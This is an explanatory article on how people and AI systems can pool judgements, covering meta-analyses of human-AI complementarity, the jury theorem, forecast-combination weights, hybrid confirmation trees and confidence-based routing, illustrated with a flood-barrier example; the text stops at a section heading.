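# Human-AI hybrid wisdom: how people and AI systems could reach better judgements together, and what makes the result unreliable

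## What joint human-AI judgement means and where the idea comes from

A hybrid judgement is one reached through a procedure that uses input from both people and AI systems. A radiologist who consults a program's assessment while reading a scan makes hybrid judgements, and so does a firm that averages its analysts' forecasts with those of a language model. The idea behind "hybrid wisdom" is that such procedures can produce better judgements than people or AI systems reach separately, including on large questions about what to do and what to aim at.

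Suppose a coastal town must decide whether to build a flood barrier. Residents know which streets flooded in the last storm, who would move away, and what the salt marsh on the proposed site means to them. An AI system can analyse decades of tide records and the engineering reports on a hundred other barriers. The town combines their judgements and decides to build a barrier four metres high. This decision can be better than the one either would have reached alone only if each knows something the other doesn't, or at least makes different mistakes. The town also needs a procedure that selects the better-founded view on each point, which is harder. If it accepts the system's poor opinion about the marsh and rejects its good one about the tides, it gains nothing from combining the two.

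In an interview with UBS, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman treated judgement as a form of measurement in which somebody assigns a value on a scale, such as a probability or a size, under uncertainty. The average error of many such judgements is their bias, and their scatter is noise. A collective judgement is one that a group reaches by voting, averaging or discussion. Wisdom here means thinking that avoids large errors about what to do and what to aim at. Cotton-Barratt uses the word similarly in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. Wisdom also includes knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, which Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, count as part of metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking. A town is clever but not wise if it calculates the best height for its flood wall to the centimetre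 and never asks whether the lowest streets should move uphill.

Deference means adopting another's judgement because it is theirs, either in place of or alongside one's own reasons. It is often sensible, as when a council takes a hydrologist's word about storm surges. Dependence means being unable to judge well once the AI is gone. Deference can occur without dependence. For example, a council may defer to an AI system for years and still be able to read a tide table itself.

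### Beating the human and beating both

Complementarity means that a human-AI combination does better than both the best human alone and the AI alone. Many claims about human-AI collaboration rest on a weaker comparison with only the human. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use "human augmentation" for a combination that beats the human and "human-AI synergy" for one that beats both the human and the AI.

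AI help can make people more accurate without making the combination more accurate than the AI alone. In one experiment, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Alone they were right 55% of the time, and the AI was right 73% of the time. Participants who saw the AI's prediction before answering were right 69% of the time, which was 14 points better than people alone but still worse than the AI. The same design applied to photographs of birds gave 81% for people, 73% for the AI and 90% for the two together. Only the bird result shows complementarity, because there the combination was more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

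Averages over many experiments look more like the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, using Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations (0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium). Human-AI combinations did better than humans alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the human and the AI by 0.23. The same three researchers have since built a review of generative AI experiments that AI agents carry out and keep up to date. Its October 2026 run (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, with similar results. Combinations gained 0.53 over humans alone and lost 0.35 against the better of the two. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes concern that second comparison. The other experiments never measured the AI by itself, so they can't show whether the people were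 helping.

Results varied widely between experiments, and the negative average largely reflects one way of combining people and AI. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Other designs have met the stricter standard. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), mixed groups did better at a word-guessing task than groups of only people or only AI agents. The averages still rule out general claims like the one in the preprint *Hybrid Wisdom* (2025) that AI-aided workers "consistently outperform" both unaided people and autonomous AI systems.

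The choice of human baseline matters too. If two people and an AI beat one person, the improvement may come from the second person rather than the AI. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, 2026) therefore compares a hybrid procedure with a majority vote of three people, as well as with individuals and the AI. In some settings, the hybrid needs to beat only the unaided human, because law or ethics requires a human decision. The flood barrier may be one of these cases. Residents have a claim to a say in what happens to their town even if it doesn't make the verdict more accurate, and an accuracy score does not measure that claim.

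### Why pooling can work

The hope that combined judgements can beat individual ones is much older than AI. The best-known example is *Vox Populi* (1907), in which the statistician Francis Galton analysed 787 tickets from a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth. Competitors paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Half the guesses fell between 1,162 and 1,236 pounds. Galton took the median guess as the crowd's judgement and reported it as 1,207 pounds, against a true weight of 1,198.

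Galton's figures for the median guess and the ox's weight were both slightly wrong. Wallis (2014) went back to the worksheets in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* and found that the median was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197. The mean of all the guesses, which Galton published only in a later letter, was also 1,197 pounds, the same as the ox's weight.

That result was partly luck, but statistics also helps explain it. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds. If they were independent and unbiased, the average of 787 of them would typically miss by 62 divided by the square root of 787, or about 2 pounds, because overestimates cancel underestimates. Averaging does not reduce bias, however. If everyone had guessed 50 pounds too low because of the same misleading rule of thumb, the average would have been 50 pounds too low no matter how many people guessed.

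Galton noted that the competitors' judgements were "uninfluenced by oratory and the like", and compared the average competitor to an average voter. Perry-Coste (1907) soon objected to the comparison in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, suspecting that the great majority were butchers, farmers and others who judged the weight of cattle as part of their work. If so, the ox competition shows what a crowd of fairly skilled judges can do, and is weaker evidence about voters.

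Skill and independence are also the two conditions in the jury theorem, the mathematical case for pooling judgements that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem concerns a choice between two answers, one of them correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it assumes that every judge has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half (competence), and that whether one judge is right has no statistical bearing on whether another is (independence). The probability that the majority is right then rises towards certainty as the group grows, counting only odd-sized groups to avoid ties.

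If three judges are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is right in either case, so its accuracy is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, or 78.4%. With five such judges, the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

The same arithmetic makes a majority less accurate than a single judge when the judges are wrong more often than right. Three independent judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time, and a larger group would do worse.

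A lack of independence is harder to notice. Even people who vote in secret and have never met may have read the same misleading report. Suppose that one question in four comes with misleading evidence, and that each judge is right 10% of the time on those questions and 90% of the time on the rest. Each judge is still right 70% of the time on average, but a majority of three is now right 73.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% for independent judges. Adding more judges can never raise the figure above 75%, the share of questions on which the evidence points the right way. An AI system that advises every member of a group is a shared influence of this kind. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) raise the possibility that several AI-assisted contributions add less diversity than one would expect from their number.

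Condorcet also assumed that the judges are equally accurate, which is seldom true of people and AI systems. If an AI that is right 90% of the time votes with two people who are each right 60% of the time, and all three judge independently, the majority is right 79.2% of the time. That is much better than either person alone but much worse than the AI alone, so plain majority voting is enough to produce the pattern in the meta-analyses. Giving the AI more weight would avoid the loss, provided somebody knew which of them was more accurate.

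### Questions with and without an answer key

Whether anybody can know that depends on the kind of question, and the decision about the barrier involves three kinds. Some questions are checkable now, such as how many houses in the town stand less than three metres above the sea. Others are checkable later, such as whether the water will pass a given mark before 2040. The third kind is uncheckable, because there is no accepted answer or outcome against which to score a judgement. Examples are how much today's taxpayers owe to the people who will live in the town in 2100, and whether a marsh is worth more than the houses behind it.

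A question can have a right answer even if nobody can check it. Sources differ on which questions have one. A social psychology textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong puts a jury's verdict among tasks with no clearly correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats guilt as a fact about the past, though the available evidence may never settle it. It leaves open whether there are moral and political facts, and notes that jury theorems, which are about pooling judgements, need only a standard of correctness that does not depend on how the group decides. Such a theorem can therefore hold for questions whose answers nobody will ever be able to check.

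It is hard to apply. For hotel reviews, researchers can measure that people are right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and choose a procedure accordingly. For the marsh, nobody can establish whether the residents or the AI are right more than half the time, and if they are right less often than that, pooling their judgements makes the result worse. There is also no feedback to correct misplaced trust.

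Most of the evidence on hybrid judgement comes from questions whose answers can be checked. Both meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments with a quantitative measure of performance, and about 85% of the effect sizes in the earlier one came from tasks where participants chose from a fixed set of options. But people mostly hope to use hybrid judgement on questions whose answers can't be checked. If a system predicts tides well, that is some evidence that it would also judge well what a town should do with its marshes, but probably not much, since it could predict tides through skill with data that has no bearing on what the town should value.

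### The lines of work that meet here

Most of the vocabulary comes from research on collective intelligence. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) distinguishes the wisdom of crowds, in which people judge independently and a rule combines their answers, from collective intelligence in a narrower sense, in which members interact and adapt to one another. "Hybrid intelligence" extends the idea to groups with AI members. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) takes the established definition from a 2019 paper by Dellermann and colleagues. It requires that people and AI achieve better results together than either could separately, and that they keep learning from each other. The hotel-review pairs do not meet this definition, however much the AI helped. Yasseri and colleagues call complementarity "an empirical achievement", meaning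 that it has to be demonstrated case by case.

The reviews in this field are stronger on what hybrid groups might do than on what they have done. Hemmatian and colleagues describe the understanding of such groups as at an early stage, because most network research has studied groups of only people or only AI agents. The case for hybrids also tends to start from a list of what machines lack. Cui and Yasseri include contextual and emotional understanding. In *Amplifying Human Creativity and Problem Solving with AI Through Generative Collective Intelligence* (2025), Kehler, Page and colleagues argue that AI should organise a group's reasoning as well as take part in it, and they credit people with more creativity and a better grasp of context. Any advantage that depends on a weakness in AI systems will disappear if the systems overcome it, and on the decision tasks in Vaccaro and colleagues'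 2026 review, AI alone already outperformed people alone.

One practical project is the European Union's HACID, described in CORDIS's *Hybrid collective intelligence*. Human experts and AI contribute independently to a pooled answer. The project's coordinator, Vito Trianni, reports that in medical diagnosis the combination did better than either alone. The project also worked with Britain's Met Office on tools for planning climate adaptation, which is close to the flood-barrier case, but a gain in accuracy is not among the reported results of that work.

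Forecasting research contributed the practice of scoring judgements against outcomes. Wallis points out that the guess-the-weight contest Galton studied, which involved an ox, was an early forecasting competition, some sixty years before a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger won wide acceptance for combining forecasts. In modern forecasting tournaments, many people assign probabilities to future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. This makes tournaments a natural place to test whether people still improve an AI's predictions.

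Deliberative democracy, the view that citizens should reason together before they decide, fits less easily with Condorcet. Discussion gives each person more information but also reduces the differences between people. Hemmatian and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw one another's estimates converged, grew more confident and became less accurate as a group. Discussion can therefore improve each person's judgement and still make the group's combined judgement worse. AI has entered this field as a mediator. The Habermas Machine, for example, drafts statements that a divided group might endorse.

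Writers on AI safety took up the subject because they worried that clever action may be automated faster than wise action. This worry led to the 2024 essay competition that Cotton-Barratt announced.

These traditions have produced five main arrangements, and the town could use any of them for its barrier. In independent aggregation, residents and the AI record their answers without seeing each other's, and a fixed rule combines them. Under one such rule, Berger's hybrid confirmation tree, an answer is accepted if one person and the AI agree on it, and otherwise a second person answers. With the AI as adviser, the town engineer sees the system's recommended height before or while forming a view, and then decides. An AI mediator reads residents' opinions and proposes statements that most of them might accept. In AI drafting with human approval, the system writes the plan, and residents rate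 it, send it back or approve it. The fifth arrangement differs from the others more in the question than in the procedure. The council asks an AI adviser what the town owes to its inhabitants in 2100, and no one can use later floods to check whether the advice was good.

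## Combining human and AI judgements made independently

After the town collects separate judgements from its residents and its AI system, it needs a rule for combining them. For numbers, such as the height of a storm surge, it can take a weighted average. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a street will flood, it can use the hybrid confirmation tree. It can also use the AI's answers where the AI's confidence is high and leave the other questions to people. Under each rule, people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so the AI's mistakes can't influence them.

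### Weighted averaging

Suppose that the town engineer and the AI both estimate surge heights, and that neither is biased. The AI's estimates have an error variance of 0.04, which means that the squared error averages 0.04 square metres and a typical miss is 20 centimetres. The engineer's error variance is 0.06, for a typical miss of about 24 centimetres. If the pooled estimate gives the AI a weight w and the engineer the remaining 1 − w, its error is the same weighted average of their two errors. Squaring that error and averaging over many storms gives

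variance of the pool = w²A + (1 − w)²B + 2w(1 − w)C

Here A is the AI's error variance and B the engineer's. C is the covariance of their errors, the average of the two errors multiplied together, which is positive when the engineer and the AI tend to miss in the same direction. The variance is lowest where its slope with respect to w is zero, that is, where 2wA − 2(1 − w)B + 2(1 − 2w)C = 0. Solving for w gives the best weight for the AI:

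w = (B − C) / (A + B − 2C)

Bates and Granger introduced this approach in 1969, in a paper later reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010). They used the past errors of two sets of airline passenger forecasts to combine them, and found that the composite could have a lower mean squared error than either set.

If the errors of the AI and the engineer are uncorrelated, C is zero and the AI's weight is 0.06/0.10 = 0.6. The pool's variance is then 0.36 × 0.04 + 0.16 × 0.06 = 0.024, and its typical error is about 15 centimetres. Although the engineer is less accurate than the AI, including the engineer's judgement improves the estimate considerably.

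If both rely on the same faulty tide gauge and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, C rises to 0.8 × √(0.04 × 0.06), or about 0.039. The best weight for the AI then rises to 0.96, and the pool's variance is about 0.04, the same as for the AI alone. Pooling now gains almost nothing, although the engineer is as accurate as before. At a correlation of about 0.82 the engineer's best weight reaches zero, and above that it is negative, because the two share their mistakes and the engineer's are larger. When the engineer's estimate is above the AI's, both are then probably too high, so the best correction is downwards, away from the engineer's estimate.

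The lecture notes *COMBINATION OF FORECASTS* conclude from the formula that, if two forecasts are equally accurate, one should combine an existing forecast with the one whose errors have the lower covariance with its own. For the town, this could mean pairing the AI with somebody who has watched the streets flood rather than with another, equally accurate engineer who has the same data.

According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), a pool with the best weights is never less accurate than the better source, as long as both sources are unbiased and their error variances stay constant. But nobody knows the best weights, so the town has to estimate A, B and C from past storms, and it may have records of only a dozen. The estimated weights can be so inaccurate that it works better to ignore the records. Giving every forecast the same weight is the most common and most successful approach,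 according to *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination*.

In the surge example, equal weights work well when the errors are uncorrelated. An equally weighted average then has a variance of 0.025, almost as good as the optimal 0.024, and any weight on the AI between 0.2 and 1 beats the AI alone. But at a correlation of 0.8, that average has a variance of 0.045, which is worse than the AI's 0.04. Equal weights stop improving on the AI alone at a correlation of about 0.61, so the town needs some idea of how far the errors overlap, but not precise weights.

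### When a weaker source still helps

A similar calculation works for biased sources too, and it gives a general test of whether a second opinion is worth using. Take an existing forecast g, a second forecast f and the outcome y. Let d = f − g be the disagreement between the forecasts, and e = g − y the error of g. Moving g a fraction λ of the way towards f changes its error from e to e + λd. Writing E[ ] for the average over many questions, the mean squared error becomes

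E[(e + λd)²] = E[e²] + 2λE[de] + λ²E[d²]

One way to combine two forecasts is to start with the human forecast and add λd, where d is the AI forecast minus the human forecast and λ is the weight given to that difference. If e is the human forecast minus the outcome, the expected squared error of the combined forecast is lowest at λ = −E[de]/E[d²], where it is E[de]²/E[d²] lower than that of the human forecast alone. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) derives this result for probability forecasts. If a prediction market puts the chance of an interest-rate cut at 70%, a language model puts it at 55%, and the best λ is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%.

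Whether a step towards f helps depends on E[de]. If f tends to lie below g when g is too high, and above g when g is too low, then E[de] is negative and a step towards f helps. If E[de] is zero, the disagreement carries no usable information about the errors of g, and the best step is zero. E[de] is always negative when f is more accurate than g, but it can also be negative when f is less accurate. In the surge example with uncorrelated errors, let g be the AI's estimate and f the engineer's. Then E[de] is −0.04 and E[d²] is 0.10, so the best step is 0.4 and the improvement is 0.016, which reduces the variance from 0.04 to 0.024, as before.

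Real forecasts can also improve when pooled with less accurate ones. Tiwari and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. The best of their four language models scored about 25% worse than the existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models, but a pool that included the language models scored 3.35% better than those existing forecasts.

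Tiwari and colleagues also tested the effect of independence by showing the models the existing forecast before asking for theirs. The models' own forecasts became more accurate (their Brier score improved from 0.102 to 0.098) but less useful for improving the existing ones. Their correlation with the existing forecasts rose from 0.60 to 0.84, and the improvement they could bring to those forecasts fell by about half. The researchers do not attribute the whole loss to imitation.

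### Weights in a mixed crowd

Another problem arises when a crowd includes several AI systems, because they may share errors. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, studied this with news headlines about groups defined by age, ethnicity or gender. Half the headlines were genuine. In the other half, an earlier study had swapped the groups. For example, it changed a headline about men being more likely than women to feel better off into one about women being more likely than men. People in that study had rated how likely each headline was to be real, and Abels and Lenaerts gave the same task to 18 language models.

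The average person was right 55% of the time. Every model did better, and the best, GPT-4o, was right 72.1% of the time. But the models were no less biased. Abels and Lenaerts measured bias as the gap between the probabilities that a person or model assigned to comparable headlines about two groups. On genuine headlines about ethnicity, people's ratings favoured White people over African Americans by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average of eight models did so by 0.24.

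To measure how far mistakes coincided, the study used Yule's Q. For two judges, count the headlines that both get right (N₁₁), that both get wrong (N₀₀), and that only one or only the other gets right (N₁₀ and N₀₁). Then

Q = (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₁₀N₀₁) / (N₁₁N₀₀ + N₁₀N₀₁)

Q is 0 when judges make mistakes independently and approaches 1 as they make mistakes on the same headlines. It averaged 0.39 among people, 0.86 among models and 0.55 in mixed groups. Eight models are therefore much less useful than eight independent judges, and the problem grows when a whole population consults the same system.

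Abels and Lenaerts then formed crowds of eight and combined the members' ratings in three ways: a simple average, a weighted average with one fixed weight per member, and a method called ExpertiseTrees, which can give each member a different weight for each topic.

| Crowd of eight | Simple average | Fixed weights | Weights by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| Models drawn at random | 65.2% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
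| People and random models | 64.1% | 70.4% | 77.7% |
| Models with the best benchmark scores | 65.4% | 73.8% | 75.2% |
| People and the best-scoring models | 67.8% | 77.2% | 81.3% |

A mixed crowd gave the best result by some distance and was also more accurate than GPT-4o alone. But under a simple average, people and random models together did slightly worse than random models alone. Abels and Lenaerts conclude that mixed crowds did better under both simple and weighted averaging, but for simple averages this holds only when the crowd includes the best-scoring models. Even then, a simple average was less accurate than GPT-4o.

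Much of the improvement came from the weights. Weighting by topic raised the all-human crowd from 61.1% to 74.9%, above the best single model, probably because different people were reliable on different topics. The models were too alike for weighting to help them as much. Weighting also reduced bias. For genuine headlines about ethnicity, the simple average of people and the best-scoring models had a bias of 0.23, about the same as for models alone, and weighting by topic lowered it to 0.04.

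The researchers set these weights using headlines whose status they knew, though they always tested them on other headlines. A group without such answers could only use the simple average, where mixing helped little or not at all. The study also covers only one set of headlines, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it used.

### Tie-breaking by a second person

Berger's hybrid confirmation tree doesn't need a record of past errors. One person and the AI each give a yes-or-no answer, and a second person decides if they disagree. Neither person sees the AI's answer.

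Let h be the probability that a person is right and a the probability that the AI is right. The tree gets the right answer if the first person and the AI are both right, which has probability ha. It also does so if the AI is wrong and both people are right, with probability h²(1 − a), or if the first person is wrong and the AI and the second person are right, with probability (1 − h)ah. Its accuracy is therefore

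ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah

If people are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, this comes to 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826, or 82.6%. The first person and the AI disagree with probability h(1 − a) + (1 − h)a, so the tree needs a second person in 14% + 24% = 38% of cases, or 1.38 people per decision on average. A majority vote of three such people is right 78.4% of the time and needs 2.42 people per decision on average, even if the third votes only when the first two disagree.

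Whether the tree also beats the AI alone is a harder test. It departs from the AI's answer only when both people reject that answer. This corrects a mistake if the AI is wrong and both people are right, with probability (1 − a)h², and introduces one if the AI is right and both people are wrong, with probability a(1 − h)². The tree does better than the AI when the corrections outnumber the new mistakes, which means that

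a < h² / (h² + (1 − h)²)

The right-hand side is the probability that two independent people are right, given that they agree. For people who are right 70% of the time, it is 0.49/0.58, or 84.5%. If the AI is more accurate than that and disagrees with both people, they are more likely to be wrong than right. This threshold rises steeply with human accuracy, from 69.2% for people who are right 60% of the time to 98.8% for people who are right 90% of the time.

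The table gives the tree's accuracy for people who are right 70% of the time.

| AI alone | Tree | Cases that need a second person |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74.2% | 46% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 42% |
| 80% | 82.6% | 38% |
| 90% | 86.8% | 34% |
| 95% | 88.9% | 32% |

The tree gains only 4.2 points of accuracy for every 10 that the AI gains. With a 95% accurate AI, the tree is about six points less accurate than the AI alone. Even with a perfect AI, the tree would be only 91% accurate, because the two people would still both be wrong 9% of the time. The tree beats a majority vote of three people whenever the AI is more accurate than one person. In this example, it therefore beats both the vote and the AI alone when the AI's accuracy is between 70% and 84.5%.

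All these figures assume that errors are independent, both between people and between people and the AI. To model dependent errors, Berger has one judge copy another's answer some of the time and decide separately the rest of the time. Suppose the AI copies the first person half the time but is still right 80% of the time overall. The tree's accuracy falls from 82.6% to 78.4%, which is less than the AI achieves alone. The first person and the AI now agree on a wrong answer in 16.5% of cases instead of 6%, and nobody calls for a second opinion on those. The procedure looks more efficient because it needs a second person in only 17% of cases, and a town that judged it by how often people and the AI agreed would think it had improved.

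Errors that people share with each other also lower accuracy. If the second person copies the first person's answer half the time and the AI is independent of both, the tree is right 76.3% of the time. That is still better than the 72.1% for a majority vote of three people correlated in the same way, which is one reason to replace a human voter with an AI that makes different mistakes.

Berger tested the tree on six existing datasets: two on diagnosing skin cancer from photographs, two on geopolitical forecasting, one on spotting deepfake videos and one on predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The skin cancer judgements came from 157 dermatologists in one dataset and 145 in the other. In every dataset the tree was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 points (rearrest) to 10.4 points (one of the skin cancer datasets), and it needed 28% to 44% fewer human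 decisions. It was also more accurate than majority votes of 15 people.

It was also less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets. This held even for rearrest, where the AI was only slightly better than people, but its decisions were about as correlated with people's decisions as those were with one another. The results agree well with the formula once it includes the correlations Berger measured. So the complementarity that is possible in theory did not appear, and better AI systems will usually make it harder to achieve with this rule unless the people improve too.

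The case for the tree is therefore strongest where a person must approve each decision, because it guarantees that at least one person reached the final answer unaided. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on ten datasets and found the tree more accurate than letting people decide after seeing the AI's recommendation. The tree also lets an organisation choose which mistakes to risk, because the AI usually produces a probability and somebody has to set the cut-off above which it counts as a yes. If a clinic sets the cut-off so low that the AI flags every mole, one dermatologist's suspicion is enough for a diagnosis of cancer. If the cut-off is so high that the AI flags none, both dermatologists must suspect cancer. Screening programmes would want a low cut-off, because for them a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm.

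### Routing by confidence

Under the tree, two mistaken people can overrule the AI even where it is almost certainly right. Routing prevents this by giving people only the cases on which the AI's confidence is low. The AI answers every question and attaches a confidence score. If the score is above a threshold, its answer stands, and otherwise people answer. Compared with using the AI alone, the gain in accuracy is

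share of cases sent to people × (human accuracy − AI accuracy on those cases)

This formula doesn't include overall accuracy, so people can be worse than the AI on average and still improve the combined judgements, if the confidence score picks out cases on which they are better.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested routing at Google DeepMind on the task of checking whether AI-written sentences are true, which matters for supervising AI systems. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' replies to users, each with a reference verdict from high-quality human raters. Their AI checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, taking the most common verdict as its answer and the share of valid runs that gave that verdict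 as its confidence.

The human raters were paid participants recruited through Prolific, with no particular training in fact-checking. In the first round, 475 of them worked without AI help. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict, from an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right only 80.6% of the time. If their errors had been independent, five raters of this accuracy would have produced a correct majority about 90% of the time, so the raters evidently tended to fail on the same sentences.

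The AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, much more often than the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. People were also less accurate on these sentences than on the others, but their accuracy fell much less than the AI's. Sending the 280 sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. As the formula predicts, this 1.6-point gain equals the share of sentences sent to people (14.6%) multiplied by their advantage over the AI on those sentences (10.8 points).

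This is complementarity in the strict sense, on a realistic task where the AI was clearly better than people overall. The gain is modest, and the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which probably inflates it a little. However, a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the gain did not depend on one lucky setting. It required a confidence score that tracked accuracy fairly well, which not every AI system provides. If the checker had been just as confident in its mistakes as in its correct verdicts, routing would have sent people a typical mix of sentences, on which they were worse than the AI.

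Jain and colleagues then tested whether AI help could make people better at judging the sentences that routing sends them. This makes the human judgements less independent, and it might not work, because the AI is less accurate than the raters on these sentences. The researchers divided a new round of raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw various combinations of the AI checker's search results, selected evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. One of these nine saw a "debate" consisting of one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not.

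Showing raters the search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. Raters given this help were right 73.3% of the time. When the AI's hidden verdict was correct, they were right 79.3% of the time, against 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was incorrect, they did no worse than unaided raters (64.0% against 61.5%, a difference that could be chance). The AI had apparently found useful material even when it drew the wrong conclusion from it.

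Raters who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdicts did even better when the AI was right, at 86%. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, so the overall benefit disappeared. Raters who also saw the confidence score still relied too much on the AI, even though the score was low for all of these sentences and they had been warned that the AI could be wrong. Showing people only a verdict and a confidence score also misled them. The debate neither helped nor harmed them. Raters may have ignored it because it was twice as long as any other kind of help, and the model had not been trained to argue both sides.

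In a follow-up with more ratings per sentence, the majority verdict of people who saw the evidence was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences. Routing with these verdicts reached 91.3% accuracy overall, the highest in the study and two points above the earlier 89.3%. The evidence may not explain the whole gain, because people who had taken part before could join this round, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. The round also had no unaided group for comparison.

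The last round makes that explanation more plausible. By then, individual unaided raters were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1% at the start. Routing with unaided raters reached 90.3%, so routing still helped. But showing people the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full output, with its verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate than they were on their own. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target" for this reason. An organisation that adopted the form of help that worked best in the second round would have been wasting its effort by the last one, and would have noticed only if it had kept some raters working without the AI.

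## When the AI advises and a person decides

In the most common arrangement, a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. For example, a town engineer who has to say which streets a coming storm will flood might see the AI's prediction for each one. The advice can only change the engineer's answer where the two disagree, so its value depends on how well the engineer can tell who is more likely to be right. An engineer who always defers to the AI will be exactly as accurate as it is, and there is no benefit in having the AI if the engineer never defers. Together they will be more accurate than either would be alone only if the engineer defers mostly when the AI is right.

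### What the meta-analyses found

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. It covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The loss came from decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27 standard deviations). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.19 standard deviations. That gain is based on 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

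Results differed even more depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people did better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI did better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Their two examples, the fake hotel reviews and the bird photographs, fit this idea. The figures here assume that people and the AI made mistakes independently. They disagreed on about 48% of the hotel reviews. Always siding with the AI would have been right in 69% of those cases, but the participants were right in only about 60%. With the bird photographs, people and the AI disagreed on about 36%. Participants would have been right in 61% of those cases if they had always kept their own answer, but they were right in about 86%, so they could evidently spot many of the AI's mistakes.

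The favourable case is becoming rarer, because AI alone now usually beats people on decision tasks. In the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had arranged this in advance. This is a correlation across experiments that also differ in other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the gain.

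Whether the AI explained its answer made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 review, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest that explanations help when people can learn from experience how far to trust them. They recoded the 74 studies behind the 2024 analysis and found that a typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 cases and never told participants whether they had been right. Only ten studies gave that feedback. When the AI explained its answers and participants got feedback, people and AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.30, though the uncertainty range included zero. With explanations but no feedback, they fell short by 0.31. None of the studies assigned feedback at random,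 so other features of the experiments could explain the difference.

### People who keep their own answer

Berger and colleagues studied what goes wrong with advice by comparing it with the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second unaided person settles any disagreement between the first person and the AI. Their ten datasets contain 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. Two datasets cover skin cancer diagnosis and two cover identifying lesions during colonoscopies. In the others, people classified beer or book reviews as positive or negative, looked for fake hotel reviews, deepfake videos or false headlines, or predicted whether offenders would be arrested again. The researchers simulated the tree by pairing people who had judged the same case without help.

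The tree was more accurate than advice in every dataset, by anywhere from almost nothing for beer reviews to 6.6 percentage points for hotel reviews. The pooled advantage was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.3. But the tree also used more labour, between 1.2 and 1.5 people per case, and some of its advantage may come from the extra person. When the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third of people, the first person would have done better with advice.

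People and the AI disagreed in about a third of all cases (21% where the AI was right and 13% where it was wrong). When they disagreed, people followed the AI's advice only 34% of the time when it was right, and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. The tie-breakers, who didn't know what the AI had said, agreed with it 71% of the time when it was right and disagreed with it only 47% of the time when it was wrong.

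In 100 typical cases, people with advice settled about 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements correctly, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Tie-breakers settled about 21 correctly, as many as someone who always sided with the AI. The people who received advice were better at resisting the AI's mistakes, but they lost more by resisting its correct answers, which were more common.

### Measuring the skill

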